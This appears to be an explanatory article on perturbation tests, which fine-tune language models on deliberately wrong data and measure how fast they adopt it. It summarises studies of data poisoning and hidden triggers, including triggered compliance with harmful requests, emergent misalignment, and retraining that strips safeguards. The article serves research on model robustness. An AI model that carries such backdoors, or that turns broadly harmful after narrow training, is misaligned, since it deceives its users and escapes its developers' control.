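# Perturbation tests for whether a trained language model resists adopting injected erroneous behaviour: methods, metrics and limits

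## What is a perturbation test, and what does it mean for a model to resist?

In a perturbation test, an experimenter further trains an already trained language model on data that contains deliberate errors, and measures how quickly and how fully the model adopts them. For example, a model that adds correctly might be trained on data in which some sums are wrong, and the experimenter would count how often it makes the same kind of error. The model resists if it adopts the error more slowly or less fully than a stated reference model does under the same training. The term describes this measured difference without explaining its cause.

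Such a test is useful because training data contain mistakes, and nobody can check all of it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, list poor data as one way a model can come to behave badly, and a malicious customer uploading bad data to a developer's fine-tuning service as another. Public weights are another risk, because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it. Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, argue that a model is fundamentally unsafe if retraining easily removes its safeguards, however well it behaves beforehand.

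Three lines of research use roughly this design. Studies of data poisoning plant bad text in a training set. Anthropic, with two British institutes, found that 250 planted documents could make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared, though they added the documents to the original training rather than a later round. Studies of harmful fine-tuning measure how much retraining it takes to remove a model's safeguards. Studies of false-fact injection, such as *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), train a model on documents that assert something untrue.

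### What training does to a model

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts in small steps. In the training procedure described in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the model predicts each next token in a batch of text, and the loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. Gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. The learning rate sets how large the shift is.

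Suppose that after "7 + 5 =" the model gives 12 a probability of 0.98 and 13 a probability of 0.005. If the training text continues with 12, the loss is −ln 0.98, about 0.02, and the weights barely move. If the text continues with 13, the loss is −ln 0.005, about 5.3, and the update raises the probability of 13 and lowers that of 12. Training treats whichever token comes next in the data as correct, without checking the sum. We should therefore expect the model to adopt the error by default, and slow or missing adoption needs an explanation.

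Pretraining applies this procedure to an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set, usually to teach a task or a manner of answering. It can change all the weights or use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. A run is one complete execution of the training, and a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at some point during a run. Parts of a run are random, such as the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, and two runs that differ only in their seeds can produce somewhat different models.

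### One test, step by step

In a hypothetical test, an experimenter picks a checkpoint that adds small numbers well and confirms this on 500 sums that are held out of training. The experimenter then writes 1,000 sums with a systematic error, in which every answer is one too high, and shuffles them into 9,000 pieces of ordinary text. The dose is therefore 1,000 examples, or 10 per cent of the training set. The experimenter resumes training on this mixture, saves a checkpoint every 50 steps and tests each one on the 500 held-out sums.

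The adoption rate is the share of those sums that the model answers exactly one too high, and plotting this rate against training steps gives the adoption curve. The test uses held-out sums because a model could memorise 1,000 wrong answers and still add correctly everywhere else. The rate excludes other wrong answers because a model that answers 19 to "7 + 5", for example, has lost some of its ability to add but has not adopted the injected rule.

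The design also needs a reference arm, in which the same checkpoint is trained by the same recipe on the same text with the sums corrected. Without it, we can't separate the effect of the errors from the effect of further training. The closest published match to the whole procedure is *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), in which Tian and Rizoiu trained models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and trained matched copies on the true capitals, with the same number of rows in the same positions. They also trained a second truthful copy with a different seed to see how much two clean models disagree.

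Tian and Rizoiu's comparison with a matched copy suggests that the false facts caused little of one model's drop on a broad multiple-choice exam. The falsely trained model scored 4.39 percentage points below the original model, but only 0.31 points below the copy trained on true capitals.

Training on correct answers can itself change a model's behaviour, however. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice mixed with ordinary chat, then tried two repairs on a quarter of the bad rows. Deleting those rows had little measurable effect on the model's misbehaviour elsewhere. Replacing them with corrected answers reduced that misbehaviour by about a third. So a reference arm trained on correct sums is not interchangeable with one trained on no sums, and the choice may affect the size of the measured effect.

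A perturbation test can be quite small. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, the tendency of some models to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects after training on one narrow kind of bad example. They used LoRA to train on 5,400 examples of insecure code, which took 43 steps at 128 examples per step. They saved a checkpoint every five steps, kept 600 examples for validation, trained a reference arm on secure code, and ran everything with two seeds. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93 per cent of the insecure-coding skill by step 8, and misalignment set in only after that. Testing only at the end of training would have detected both changes but not their order.

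### Wrong sums in the prompt are a different matter

A person can also show a model wrong sums in the prompt. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, did this with lines such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by a new sum. All six models they tried picked up the add-one rule to some degree, and the two best were nearly perfect after eight examples. But prompting does not update the weights, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, so without the examples the model adds as it did before. A perturbation test does change the weights, so the model may give wrong sums even when the prompt contains no bad examples.

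Tests of robustness to typos, misleading instructions or hostile prompts therefore belong to another subject. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also leaves prompt-only attacks out of its survey. There is evidence that results do not transfer between prompting and training. Slocum and colleagues used both methods to put false facts into Llama 3.3 70B. The model used a prompted fact in related tasks but often abandoned it after a second model argued against it. When the fact came from training on 40,000 synthetic documents, mixed with as many ordinary web pages, the model usually kept to it under the same pressure, unless the fact was blatantly false.

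### Four things that "resists" can mean

A claim that a model resisted the wrong sums could mean that the model adopted them slowly, reaching some fixed adoption rate after 400 steps where the reference model needed 100. Rosati and colleagues define a version of this as weak resistance, where harmful training needs at least a given number of steps to push the model past a threshold of harmfulness. The aim is to require more steps than an attacker with a limited budget can run. Their strong resistance requires that the model never pass the threshold, however long the training goes on, which is much harder to show.

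The model may also adopt the error only partly, so that its curve rises and then levels off with, say, 40 per cent of the held-out sums wrong by one. In a short experiment, this is easy to mistake for slow adoption, because a curve that has reached 40 per cent when training stops looks much the same whether or not it would have kept rising.

A model may also give the wrong answer in the form it was trained on but fail to carry it over to new prompts. For example, it may write "7 + 5 = 13" but get the right total for a shopping bill. Tian and Rizoiu found a wide gap of this kind in all eight of their models. On direct probes, the models preferred the false capital 95.8 to 100 per cent of the time. The researchers then used a guessing game in which the model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether France's capital is one of four named cities. A fixed rule turns the answers into a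 choice among eight cities. In this game, the injected capital was chosen only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often after false training than after truthful training. A tester would therefore report no resistance from the direct probes alone, but a lot from counting only injected choices in the game.

The remaining possibility is that the model drops the error once correct training resumes. Wang and colleagues took a copy of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned through fine-tuning on insecure code, and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1 per cent. When Tian and Rizoiu trained their Qwen models further on data that left out the countries concerned, false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 prompts. Training on the true statements restored the direct answers, but not always the decisions that depended on them.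 "Correct training" therefore needs to be defined, because it can mean data without the error or data that contradicts it.

A model can also drop a behaviour without erasing it. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that after later fine-tuning had reversed a trained-in behaviour, renewed exposure brought it back faster than the model had first learned it. Because a model can adopt wrong sums immediately and lose them just as quickly, calling it resistant without naming the phase of training would mislead most readers.

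A model can have one of these properties without another, and a given measurement captures only one of them. A report has to say which one it measured, especially because the literature also uses "resistance" in other senses. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses it to mean a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution of outputs, even against training meant to make it safer, so resistance in this sense is undesirable.

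### From a curve to a cause

The experiment produces a curve showing the share of held-out sums that one model gets wrong by one at each checkpoint, under one way of prompting and scoring. Training a second model on the same data with the same recipe gives a second curve, and the gap between the two may be real or may be an accident of the seeds and prompts. A claim of resistance implies that the gap would reappear with new seeds and new sums. Even a gap that reappears may only mean that the apparently resistant model is slow to learn anything new. Rosati and colleagues guard against this with a condition they call trainability, under which a defended model should still learn harmless tasks in about as many steps as an undefended one.

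In the guessing game, false training raised injected choices by 10.3 points in Gemma-2-9B and by 1.7 points in Llama-3.1-8B. Attributing this gap to architecture would require ruling out other explanations first, because the models also come from different companies and differ in size, pretraining data and earlier fine-tuning.

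## What kinds of error are injected, and how much?

The test with wrong sums used one kind of error at one dose, spread evenly through the training text. Changing the kind of error, the dose or the spread can change whether a model looks resistant. At the same dose, the model might adopt a different error completely or hardly at all, and the same 1,000 wrong sums might have more or less effect depending on the other 9,000 texts.

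### Four corruptions at four doses

Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025), in *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination*, compared four kinds of error under the same training recipe. They used 23 models from six families, ranging from 270 million to 4 billion parameters, and a clean set of 11,265 instructions with answers. They corrupted only the answers. One corruption reverses an answer's characters, and another reverses the order of its words. The other two leave fluent English. An irrelevant answer is one taken from another instruction at random. A counterfactual answer keeps the requested format but is false, so a request for the three largest countries gets Vatican City, Monaco and San Marino.

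Each corruption replaced 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the answers. All 23 models were fine-tuned on both reversals, but only the 12 instruction-tuned ones (models already trained to follow requests) were also fine-tuned on the irrelevant and counterfactual answers, which gave 280 fine-tuned models in total. The researchers asked each one 2,018 new questions, and a separate language model judged whether the answers showed the trained pattern. The resulting adherence score is effectively an adoption rate.

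At a dose of 25 per cent, average adherence to both reversals was already near 100 per cent. Adherence to counterfactual answers levelled off at about 70 per cent, even when every training answer was counterfactual. Adherence to irrelevant answers rose slowly, and they predominated only when they made up the whole training set. This may be because nothing in a question helps to predict a randomly drawn answer, so relevant answers remain easier to learn.

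The reversal result is odd because a model that reproduced the mixture in the 25 per cent set would reverse only about a quarter of its answers. The other three quarters were normal, and nothing in the questions indicated which kind to give. The near-total reversal needs an explanation, and somebody should repeat the experiment before building on it.

Adopting the form of an error is also different from losing the underlying knowledge. Scaria and colleagues restored the reversed answers to normal order before checking the facts. At the 25 per cent dose, about 45 per cent of the word-reversed answers were then correct, compared with almost none of the character-reversed ones. The models had adopted both patterns almost completely, which a test that counted only correct answers would have missed.

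Larger models generally took up the counterfactual pattern more fully, most clearly in the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families. Scaria and colleagues call this a "capability curse". But larger models may be better at learning any new pattern, and the experiment did not check this by teaching a harmless new habit with the same recipe as a control. Under word reversal, size helped some models stay accurate. Accuracy rose from 19.6 per cent in the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 51.2 per cent in the one with 3 billion. In Gemma 3, however, the 1-billion model did worse than the 270-million one. The results therefore depend on model family, though families differ in much besides architecture.

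Instruction tuning had no consistent effect. After word reversal, the base version of the smallest Gemma 3 model was right 38.7 per cent of the time and the instruction-tuned version 8.3 per cent. The largest gap came from character reversal at the lowest dose, where the base version of Llama 3.2 3B scored 47.0 per cent and the tuned version 0.25 per cent. The 47.0 per cent score seems inconsistent with one of the same model's other scores.

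At that dose, the base Llama model had the lowest score of all 23 models on BLEU, one of several measures of word overlap with the reference answers. The tuned OLMo2 1B, the only other model with high accuracy (25.2 per cent), had the second lowest. One possible explanation is that these two models often kept answering in ordinary English. The scoring step would then have turned good answers backwards, lowering the overlap, while the judging model could still read them. If so, these two models had adopted the error less than the others. The evidence is thin, though, because some models scored lower than these two on the other overlap measures, where both also scored low.

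Repeated runs would help to settle such cases, but the training appendix gives one recipe for every model and mentions no seeds or repeats, and 280 is the number that one run per condition would produce. The error bands in the charts show variation between models, not between runs of the same model. Chance is unlikely to explain an average near 100 per cent over 23 models, but it could easily explain a gap between two of them. The baseline is also weak, because Scaria and colleagues compared the corrupted models with instruction-tuned models that had no further training and did not train any models on the clean answers for comparison. The accuracy losses they report therefore include any effect of the fine-tuning itself.

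### Errors that are easy or hard to notice

Injected errors also differ in how obvious they are. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each question. An obviously wrong answer might tell someone never to see a doctor. Across three seeds, training on subtle errors produced slightly more emergent misalignment than training on obvious ones. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because absurd or satirical answers counted as incoherent, and models trained on obvious errors gave more of them.

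How much a model shifts also depends on which facts are chosen. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) paired true answers with plausible false ones, such as "cheetah" and "tiger" for the fastest animal. They wrote each version in several styles, including news, forum posts and encyclopaedia entries, and continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) on 52 such items. Concrete, common facts shifted more than specialised ones. The most and least affected questions were largely the same across model sizes, doses and learning rates, so two experiments with different lists of facts could give different results for the same model.

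Churina and colleagues set the false share of the data at 10, 50, 90 or 100 per cent. The models gave the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time when the share was 10 per cent, and 27 to 33 per cent of the time when it was 50 per cent. At the two highest shares, the rate of false answers passed 55 per cent for every model and reached about 64 per cent for the largest. The abstract gives the 55 per cent figure for false shares of 50 per cent and above, but the detailed results do not support this. Typically, a quarter to a third of answers matched neither version. Among the rest, the proportion of false answers roughly followed the proportion of false data, whereas the reversals became dominant when they made up a quarter of the data.

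The training text in this experiment contained only statements about the chosen facts, so a 10 per cent dose of false statements meant nine true statements about those facts for every false one. An ordinary collection of web pages with the same dose might contain hardly any text that contradicted the false statements.

### Why dose has two units

An experimenter can state the dose of injected errors as a share of the training set or as a number of examples. Equal shares mean equal numbers of examples only when the models being compared train on sets of the same size.

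In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted 250 documents in the training data of models of different sizes. They gave larger models proportionally more clean text, as developers usually do, so the planted documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter one. The trigger worked on both, but when the team planted only 100 documents, it failed at every size. They trained each of 24 configurations with three seeds.

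If they had fixed the share at 0.00016 per cent instead, the smallest model would have been trained on about 12 planted documents, far fewer than the hundred that failed, and would have looked immune. At 0.0035 per cent, the largest would have been trained on about 5,400. Either share would have given the largest model over 20 times as many planted documents as the smallest.

"Near-constant" is more accurate than "constant" because models of different sizes did not behave identically. In Anthropic's charts for 250 documents, the smallest model starts producing gibberish last and ends with the weakest effect. With 500 documents, the models' curves largely overlap.

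A ranking of models can reverse depending on whether injected errors are measured by number or by share of the training data. For example, model A might adopt the add-one rule after 200 wrong sums and model B after 400, regardless of their other training data. If A trains on 10,000 examples and B on 100,000, B is more resistant by number, but A is more resistant by share because its threshold is 2% of the data and B's is 0.4%.

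| Dose | Wrong sums for A | Wrong sums for B | Outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1 per cent of the training set | 100 | 1,000 | Only B adopts the rule, so A looks more resistant |
| 300 examples | 300 | 300 | Only A adopts the rule, so B looks more resistant |

Both rows are calculated correctly. The fixed share is useful for the practical question of what happens when a given fraction of a developer's data is bad. The fixed count is a fairer test of how readily two models learn from the same bad examples, and giving both models the same training set is better still.

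Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. When they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch into German after a trigger, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80 per cent at all three training-set sizes.

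The share probably mattered much more for false facts than for triggered behaviour because clean text seldom contains anything about the trigger. Adding more of it therefore does little to counter the injected behaviour, whereas every true statement about cheetahs counters the false one. The Llama experiment also included one refused harmful request without the trigger for every poisoned one, so the direct contrast stayed at one to one while unrelated data grew. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly, but it suggests reporting how much of the remaining data contradicts the error and how much is unrelated to it, as well as the number of poisoned examples.

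For general damage to a model, the poisoned share of the data is a more natural unit. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share ε of the pretraining data and measured perplexity on clean text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a higher value means worse prediction. The relative increase in perplexity over a clean model of the same design and training length roughly followed a power law, Cεᵃ.

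The measured values of the exponent a were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and the length of training. A given increase in ε, the share of bad data, therefore does not do a fixed amount of extra damage, even for one model. A simple argument would give an exponent of 2. If the clean model is at the minimum of its loss, a small share of bad data moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε. The loss is flat there, so it rises with the square of that movement, and doubling the share should quadruple the damage.

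### When more clean data strengthens the error

So far, clean data has either weakened an error or left it alone. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a third possibility. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these lists and asked it ordinary questions. (A model can pick up a trait from another model's output even when the output shows no sign of it, provided that both started from the same weights.)

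After training on the 5,000 lists alone, the model never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, without the German instruction. After this training, the model answered in German 72.0 per cent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never on the control prompts. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, so the extra steps do not explain the change. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean data, produced German at most 4.0 per cent of the time.

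Clarke and colleagues also fixed the total at 30,000 lists and varied the share that was poisoned. The rate of German answers rose from 0 per cent with no poisoned lists to a peak of 58.7 per cent with 30 per cent poisoned, then fell back to 0 when all were poisoned. An experimenter who tested only the fully poisoned set would have concluded that the model was immune.

The explanation they offer concerns which features occur together. In the poisoned set, the name Michael and the task of listing numbers always appear together, so the training data cannot show which of them goes with German. The model ties the trait to the task, and an ordinary question about Michael does not involve that task. Clean lists for other users rule the task out and leave the name. Their regression model puts this into a formula for the fraction L of the trait that appears when a prompt contains the trigger:

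L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training discourages the model from linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the paper's values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with q = 1, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 3 per cent. Adding 100,000 clean ones raises it to about 76 per cent. This is close to the measured 72 per cent, but that proves little because the constants were picked for illustration. For a fixed total number of examples, the formula with q = 1 puts the peak at about half poisoned, above the measured 30 per cent. A poorer match between the tasks would lower that share, and the measured peak also moved between repeated experiments.

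The effect also occurs outside hidden traits in number lists. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 600 requests from a user named Michael, answered with obsolete names of American birds. When Michael was mentioned, the model wrote like someone from the nineteenth century 8.1 per cent of the time. Adding 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current bird names, raised that rate to 71.9 per cent.

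The effect has limits. When the researchers removed the names from the number-list data, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings. Replacing all the clean lists with general instructions also reduced the rate to zero. The language-model experiments used two fairly small models and mostly LoRA. A set of plain wrong sums has no trigger, so the effect may not occur there at all. But an experimenter can add a trigger by accident, for instance by taking the wrong sums from one source and the correct ones from another with a different layout.

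Results at one dose therefore don't show what happens at others. At 25 per cent, reversed answers had already taken over but irrelevant ones had not. At 100 per cent, both had, and the German trait had disappeared. Two models' curves might also cross, in which case their ranking would depend on the dose chosen.

### How the errors are spread, and when they arrive

Two training sets with the same number and share of errors can still distribute them differently across batches. Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with published checkpoints, and varied how many batches contained poisoned text and how much of each of those batches was poisoned. The total number of poisoned examples mattered most, but the model needed more of them when they were packed more densely into batches. The researchers suspect that learning the behaviour takes a certain number of successive updates,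 and dense packing uses up the examples in fewer updates.

The stage of pretraining made little difference. Pythia checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway, and almost the end all received fully poisoned batches at the same low learning rate. Four batches produced a high success rate at each checkpoint.

Order mattered more in fine-tuning. Errors spread evenly through the data worked best. The effect of errors placed at the start mostly did not last through the clean examples that followed. Errors at the end worked well if there were about 100 or more and the learning rate was constant. When the rate fell steadily towards zero, they had little effect because the updates had become so small. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 per cent success from 90 to 20. The number of examples needed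 is therefore a poor measure of a model's resistance unless the training settings are reported with it.

### Building a set of injected errors

A good set starts with matched answers. For the sums, the experimenter might write 10,000 questions and give each a correct answer and a wrong one, alike in length and layout. Every arm then uses the same questions, and only the answers change. Matching also removes accidental triggers, because only the error distinguishes a wrong example from a correct one. Wang and colleagues follow the same principle, with three answers to each question.

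The total number of training examples should stay fixed while the share of incorrect ones varies, or a larger share will also mean more training. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, did this with GPT-4o, using 6,000 examples at each of five shares and three seeds per condition. Their design is more useful than their conclusions, because the paper describes the effect of 10 to 25 per cent incorrect data as insignificant in one place and dramatic in another. They also drew correct and incorrect examples from separate pools, so changing the share changed which examples the model saw.

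Nested doses avoid that problem. The experimenter puts the 10,000 questions in random order once. The 1 per cent set has wrong answers to the first 100 questions, the 5 per cent set has them for the first 500, and the 25 per cent set has them for the first 2,500. All other answers are correct. Each larger dose contains all the errors of the smaller ones, so an unusually influential batch of errors at one dose is also present at the next. The set with no wrong answers serves as the reference arm. Ouyang and colleagues had no such arm and used GPT-4o without any fine-tuning as their point for fully correct data.

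When the total is fixed, though, each added error replaces a correct answer, so the adoption curve cannot separate the effects of the two changes. A second, shorter series can keep 500 wrong sums and vary the number of correct ones. If adoption rises as correct sums are added, the cause may be something like Clarke and colleagues' effect. Adding sums also lengthens training, so this series needs its own check on training length, such as an arm that repeats the smaller set for as many steps as the largest one takes.

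The test prompts must stay out of every training set. Training sets can also contain near-copies of them, so Souly and colleagues used a language model to filter out training questions that resembled the test questions. If the injected error is a rule, such as adding one to the total of a sum, new sums are enough to test it. An isolated false fact has no new instances, so the held-out prompts have to ask for the same fact in other ways. Churina and colleagues used ten formats, including multiple choice, fill-in sentences and yes-or-no questions. Some prompts should also test cases just outside the error. Souly and colleagues, for example, tried phrases that resembled their trigger. For a model trained on wrong sums, a few subtractions would show whether it had learned to add one to every total or to every number it writes.

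## How is the speed of adoption measured?

Let a(t) be the adoption rate at training step t. To compare models, an experimenter usually reduces each adoption curve to a single figure, and the choice of figure can decide which model looks more resistant. Suppose that two models train on the same wrong sums, with these adoption rates:

| Step | Model A | Model B |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 100 | 10% | 5% |
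| 200 | 35% | 15% |
| 400 | 70% | 45% |
| 800 | 80% | 82% |

B takes up the error more slowly at first but has caught up by the end.

### From a curve to a single figure

The simplest measure is the adoption rate at the last step, a(T). A ends at 80 per cent and B at 82, so A looks slightly more resistant, although the difference is only ten answers on 500 test sums. This measure ignores how adoption changed during training. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) object in *TamperTest* that a model that keeps its safeguards for 400 steps is much more resistant than one that loses them at step 50, even if both end in the same state. The result also depends on when the experimenter stops. At step 400, A stood at 70 per cent and B at 45, so B would have looked more resistant.

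Time to threshold is the first step at which the curve reaches a level τ fixed in advance:

t(τ) = min { t : a(t) ≥ τ }

The crossing usually falls between two checkpoints, so the experimenter estimates it by drawing a straight line between them. A reaches 50 per cent at about step 200 + (50 − 35)/(70 − 35) × 200 = 286, and B at about step 400 + (50 − 45)/(82 − 45) × 400 = 454. By this measure B is clearly more resistant. With a threshold of 80 per cent the order reverses, because B reaches it at about step 778 and A at step 800. Researchers in reinforcement learning have long used the same measure, and the survey *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that the measure can capture different abilities depending on the threshold.

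The result at 50 per cent is much more reliable than the one at 80. A had passed 50 per cent by step 400 and B had not, so A got there first however the curves moved between checkpoints. But both models passed 80 per cent after step 400, and their order there depends entirely on linear interpolation across a gap of 400 steps. A noisy curve can also reach the threshold once and fall back, so it is safer to require two successive checkpoints above it.

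The area under the curve uses every checkpoint. Dividing it by the length of training gives the average height of the curve:

Ā = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ a(t) dt

The experimenter takes the mean of each pair of neighbouring adoption rates, multiplies it by the number of steps between them, adds up the results and divides by T. This gives 0.54 for A and 0.41 for B. Some researchers average the recorded values instead, as in *Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer* (2023), which works there because the tests come at equal intervals. Here the early checkpoints are closer together, and a plain average would give 0.39 for A and 0.30 for B.

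Very different adoption curves can have the same area under them. A model that stays at 40 per cent adoption throughout the run produces the same area as one that stays at zero for the first 60 per cent of the run and then jumps to complete adoption.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | More resistant |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Final adoption rate | 80% | 82% | A, barely |
| Time to 50% | 286 steps | 454 steps | B |
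| Time to 80% | 800 steps | 778 steps | A, barely |
| Average height of the curve | 0.54 | 0.41 | B |

An experimenter who picks the measure after seeing these curves can call either model the more resistant one. Before training starts, the experimenter should therefore fix the measure, the threshold, the checkpoints and the last training step. The right measure depends on the practical question. A developer who wants to know how much bad data a model can take before users notice should probably use the time to a low threshold, such as 10 per cent. The final rate is suitable for finding out how far adoption eventually goes, if the curve has levelled off.

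### Runs that never reach the threshold

If training had stopped at step 400, the experimenter would know only that B needs more than 400 steps to reach 50 per cent. Statisticians call such a time censored, which typically means that observation ended before the event occurred (*Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis*, 2026).

Suppose five runs of one arm last 800 steps each. Three reach the threshold, at steps 300, 400 and 500, and the other two do not reach it. Dropping those two gives an average of 400 steps, which is too low because it leaves out the slowest runs. The more resistant a model is, the more of its runs this method drops. Entering 800 for each of the two gives an average of 560, which is also too low, since their real times are longer than 800 and may be infinite. The median is 500 however long those two runs would have taken, so it is a safe choice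 here, but it cannot be calculated once half or more of the runs fail to reach the threshold.

The figure of 560 is valid as a restricted mean survival time, which is the average of min(t, u), where t is the time to threshold and u is a fixed horizon, here 800 steps. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SurvFM enables tabular foundation models for right-censored survival prediction*, describe this quantity as the expected event-free time up to that horizon. It can be used to compare two arms if they share the same horizon and the report doesn't call the result an average time to threshold.

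Runs sometimes stop at different points, for instance because a machine fails. The Kaplan–Meier formula then estimates the share of runs still below the threshold after step t:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), over all crossing times tᵢ ≤ t

Here dᵢ is the number of runs that cross at step tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number that were still going and had not yet crossed. Suppose one of the two unfinished runs had crashed at step 450. After step 500, the estimate would be (1 − 1/5) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/2) = 0.3. The crashed run counts towards the first two factors and then drops out. The method assumes that stopping is unrelated to how soon a run would have crossed, a condition that *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) states formally. This assumption holds when a run stops because a machine failed, but probably not when the experimenter stops it because training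 is wrecking the model.

Published results sometimes combine censored runs with the rest. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) retrained Llama 3.1 8B models to recover hazardous biological knowledge. They used three seeds per setting and reported the mean number of steps until a model scored above 60 per cent on a test or diverged, meaning that its perplexity doubled. One entry has a mean of 223 steps, a standard deviation of 248 and a mean final score of 57.4 per cent. Two runs that crossed near step 80 and one that ended at step 510 without crossing would produce these figures. Several other entries are exactly 510 with scores well below 60 per cent, so 510 appears to be the training limit. If so, the mean of 223 is not close to the step count of any of the three runs, and it would be clearer to report that two crossed near step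 80 and one had not crossed by step 510.

Counting divergence as an end point causes a separate problem. At the highest learning rate, the table lists 10 steps for both the undefended model and the one protected by SpecDef, the paper's own method. By then the undefended model had recovered the knowledge and scored 61 per cent, while the protected model had diverged and scored about 20 per cent. The table marks divergence with a symbol, but anyone who compared only the step counts would treat the two outcomes as the same.

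### What the horizontal axis counts

The curves for A and B run over training steps, and a step is one update of the weights. The other common units follow from it:

examples = steps × batch size

tokens = examples × average length in tokens

epochs = examples / size of the training set

Suppose that a tenth of the training texts are wrong sums. After 100 steps with a batch size of 8, a model has trained on 800 texts, including about 80 wrong sums. A second model with a batch size of 32 has trained on 3,200 texts, including about 320 wrong sums. A plot of adoption against steps would make the second model look less resistant, even if it needed twice as many wrong sums to reach the same adoption rate. Plotting against examples removes that distortion, but the runs still differ because the second model gets a quarter as many updates from the same number of examples.

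Speed measured in any of these units depends on the learning rate. In the experiments by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, the undefended Llama model needed 93 steps on average to pass 60 per cent at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but 10 steps at 3 × 10⁻⁵. The higher rate made the same model, trained on the same data, look about nine times less resistant. Using the same learning rate for two different models doesn't fully solve this problem, since a rate that suits one may be too low for the other to learn much.

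Tokens are useful when examples vary in length, but different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Many recipes compute the loss only on the answers, in which case question tokens should not count. The curves in *A Few Steps Further* (2026), for example, measure exposure in answer tokens. Epochs hide repetition, because a model trained three times on 1,000 wrong sums has not had the same training as one trained once on 3,000 different ones.

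*FOREVER* (2026), a paper on how models forget, argues that equal numbers of training steps often don't change a model by equal amounts, and it measures time by the size of the weight updates instead. This is reasonable for the paper's purpose of deciding when a model should revisit old material. But in a perturbation test, it would hide any resistance that arises because the wrong sums barely move the model's weights.

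For most perturbation tests, it makes most sense to plot adoption against the number of injected examples the model has seen so far. The report should also give the batch size, the learning rate and its schedule, and the number of epochs, so that readers can convert to other units.

### Below the level of answers

The adoption rate changes only when an answer changes. The log-probability gap can move earlier:

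G(t) = ln Pₜ(injected answer | prompt) − ln Pₜ(correct answer | prompt)

The model that gives 12 a probability of 0.98 and 13 a probability of 0.005 after "7 + 5 =" has a gap of about −5.3. If training changes these probabilities to 0.45 and 0.30, the gap becomes about −0.4. A model that always gives its most probable answer still writes 12, so the adoption rate is still zero. But the gap has moved most of the way to zero, where the two answers are equally likely.

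The gap can also shrink without the model becoming more likely to give the injected answer. If the probability of 12 falls to 0.10 and that of 13 stays at 0.005, the gap shrinks to −3.0 only because the correct answer has become less probable. A positive gap doesn't guarantee adoption either, because some third answer may be more probable than both. The two log-probabilities are therefore worth plotting separately as well.

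A longer answer also usually has a lower probability, whatever the model has learned, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The experimenter can avoid this problem by pairing answers with the same number of tokens. Otherwise, the experimenter can divide each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens, though this changes what the gap means.

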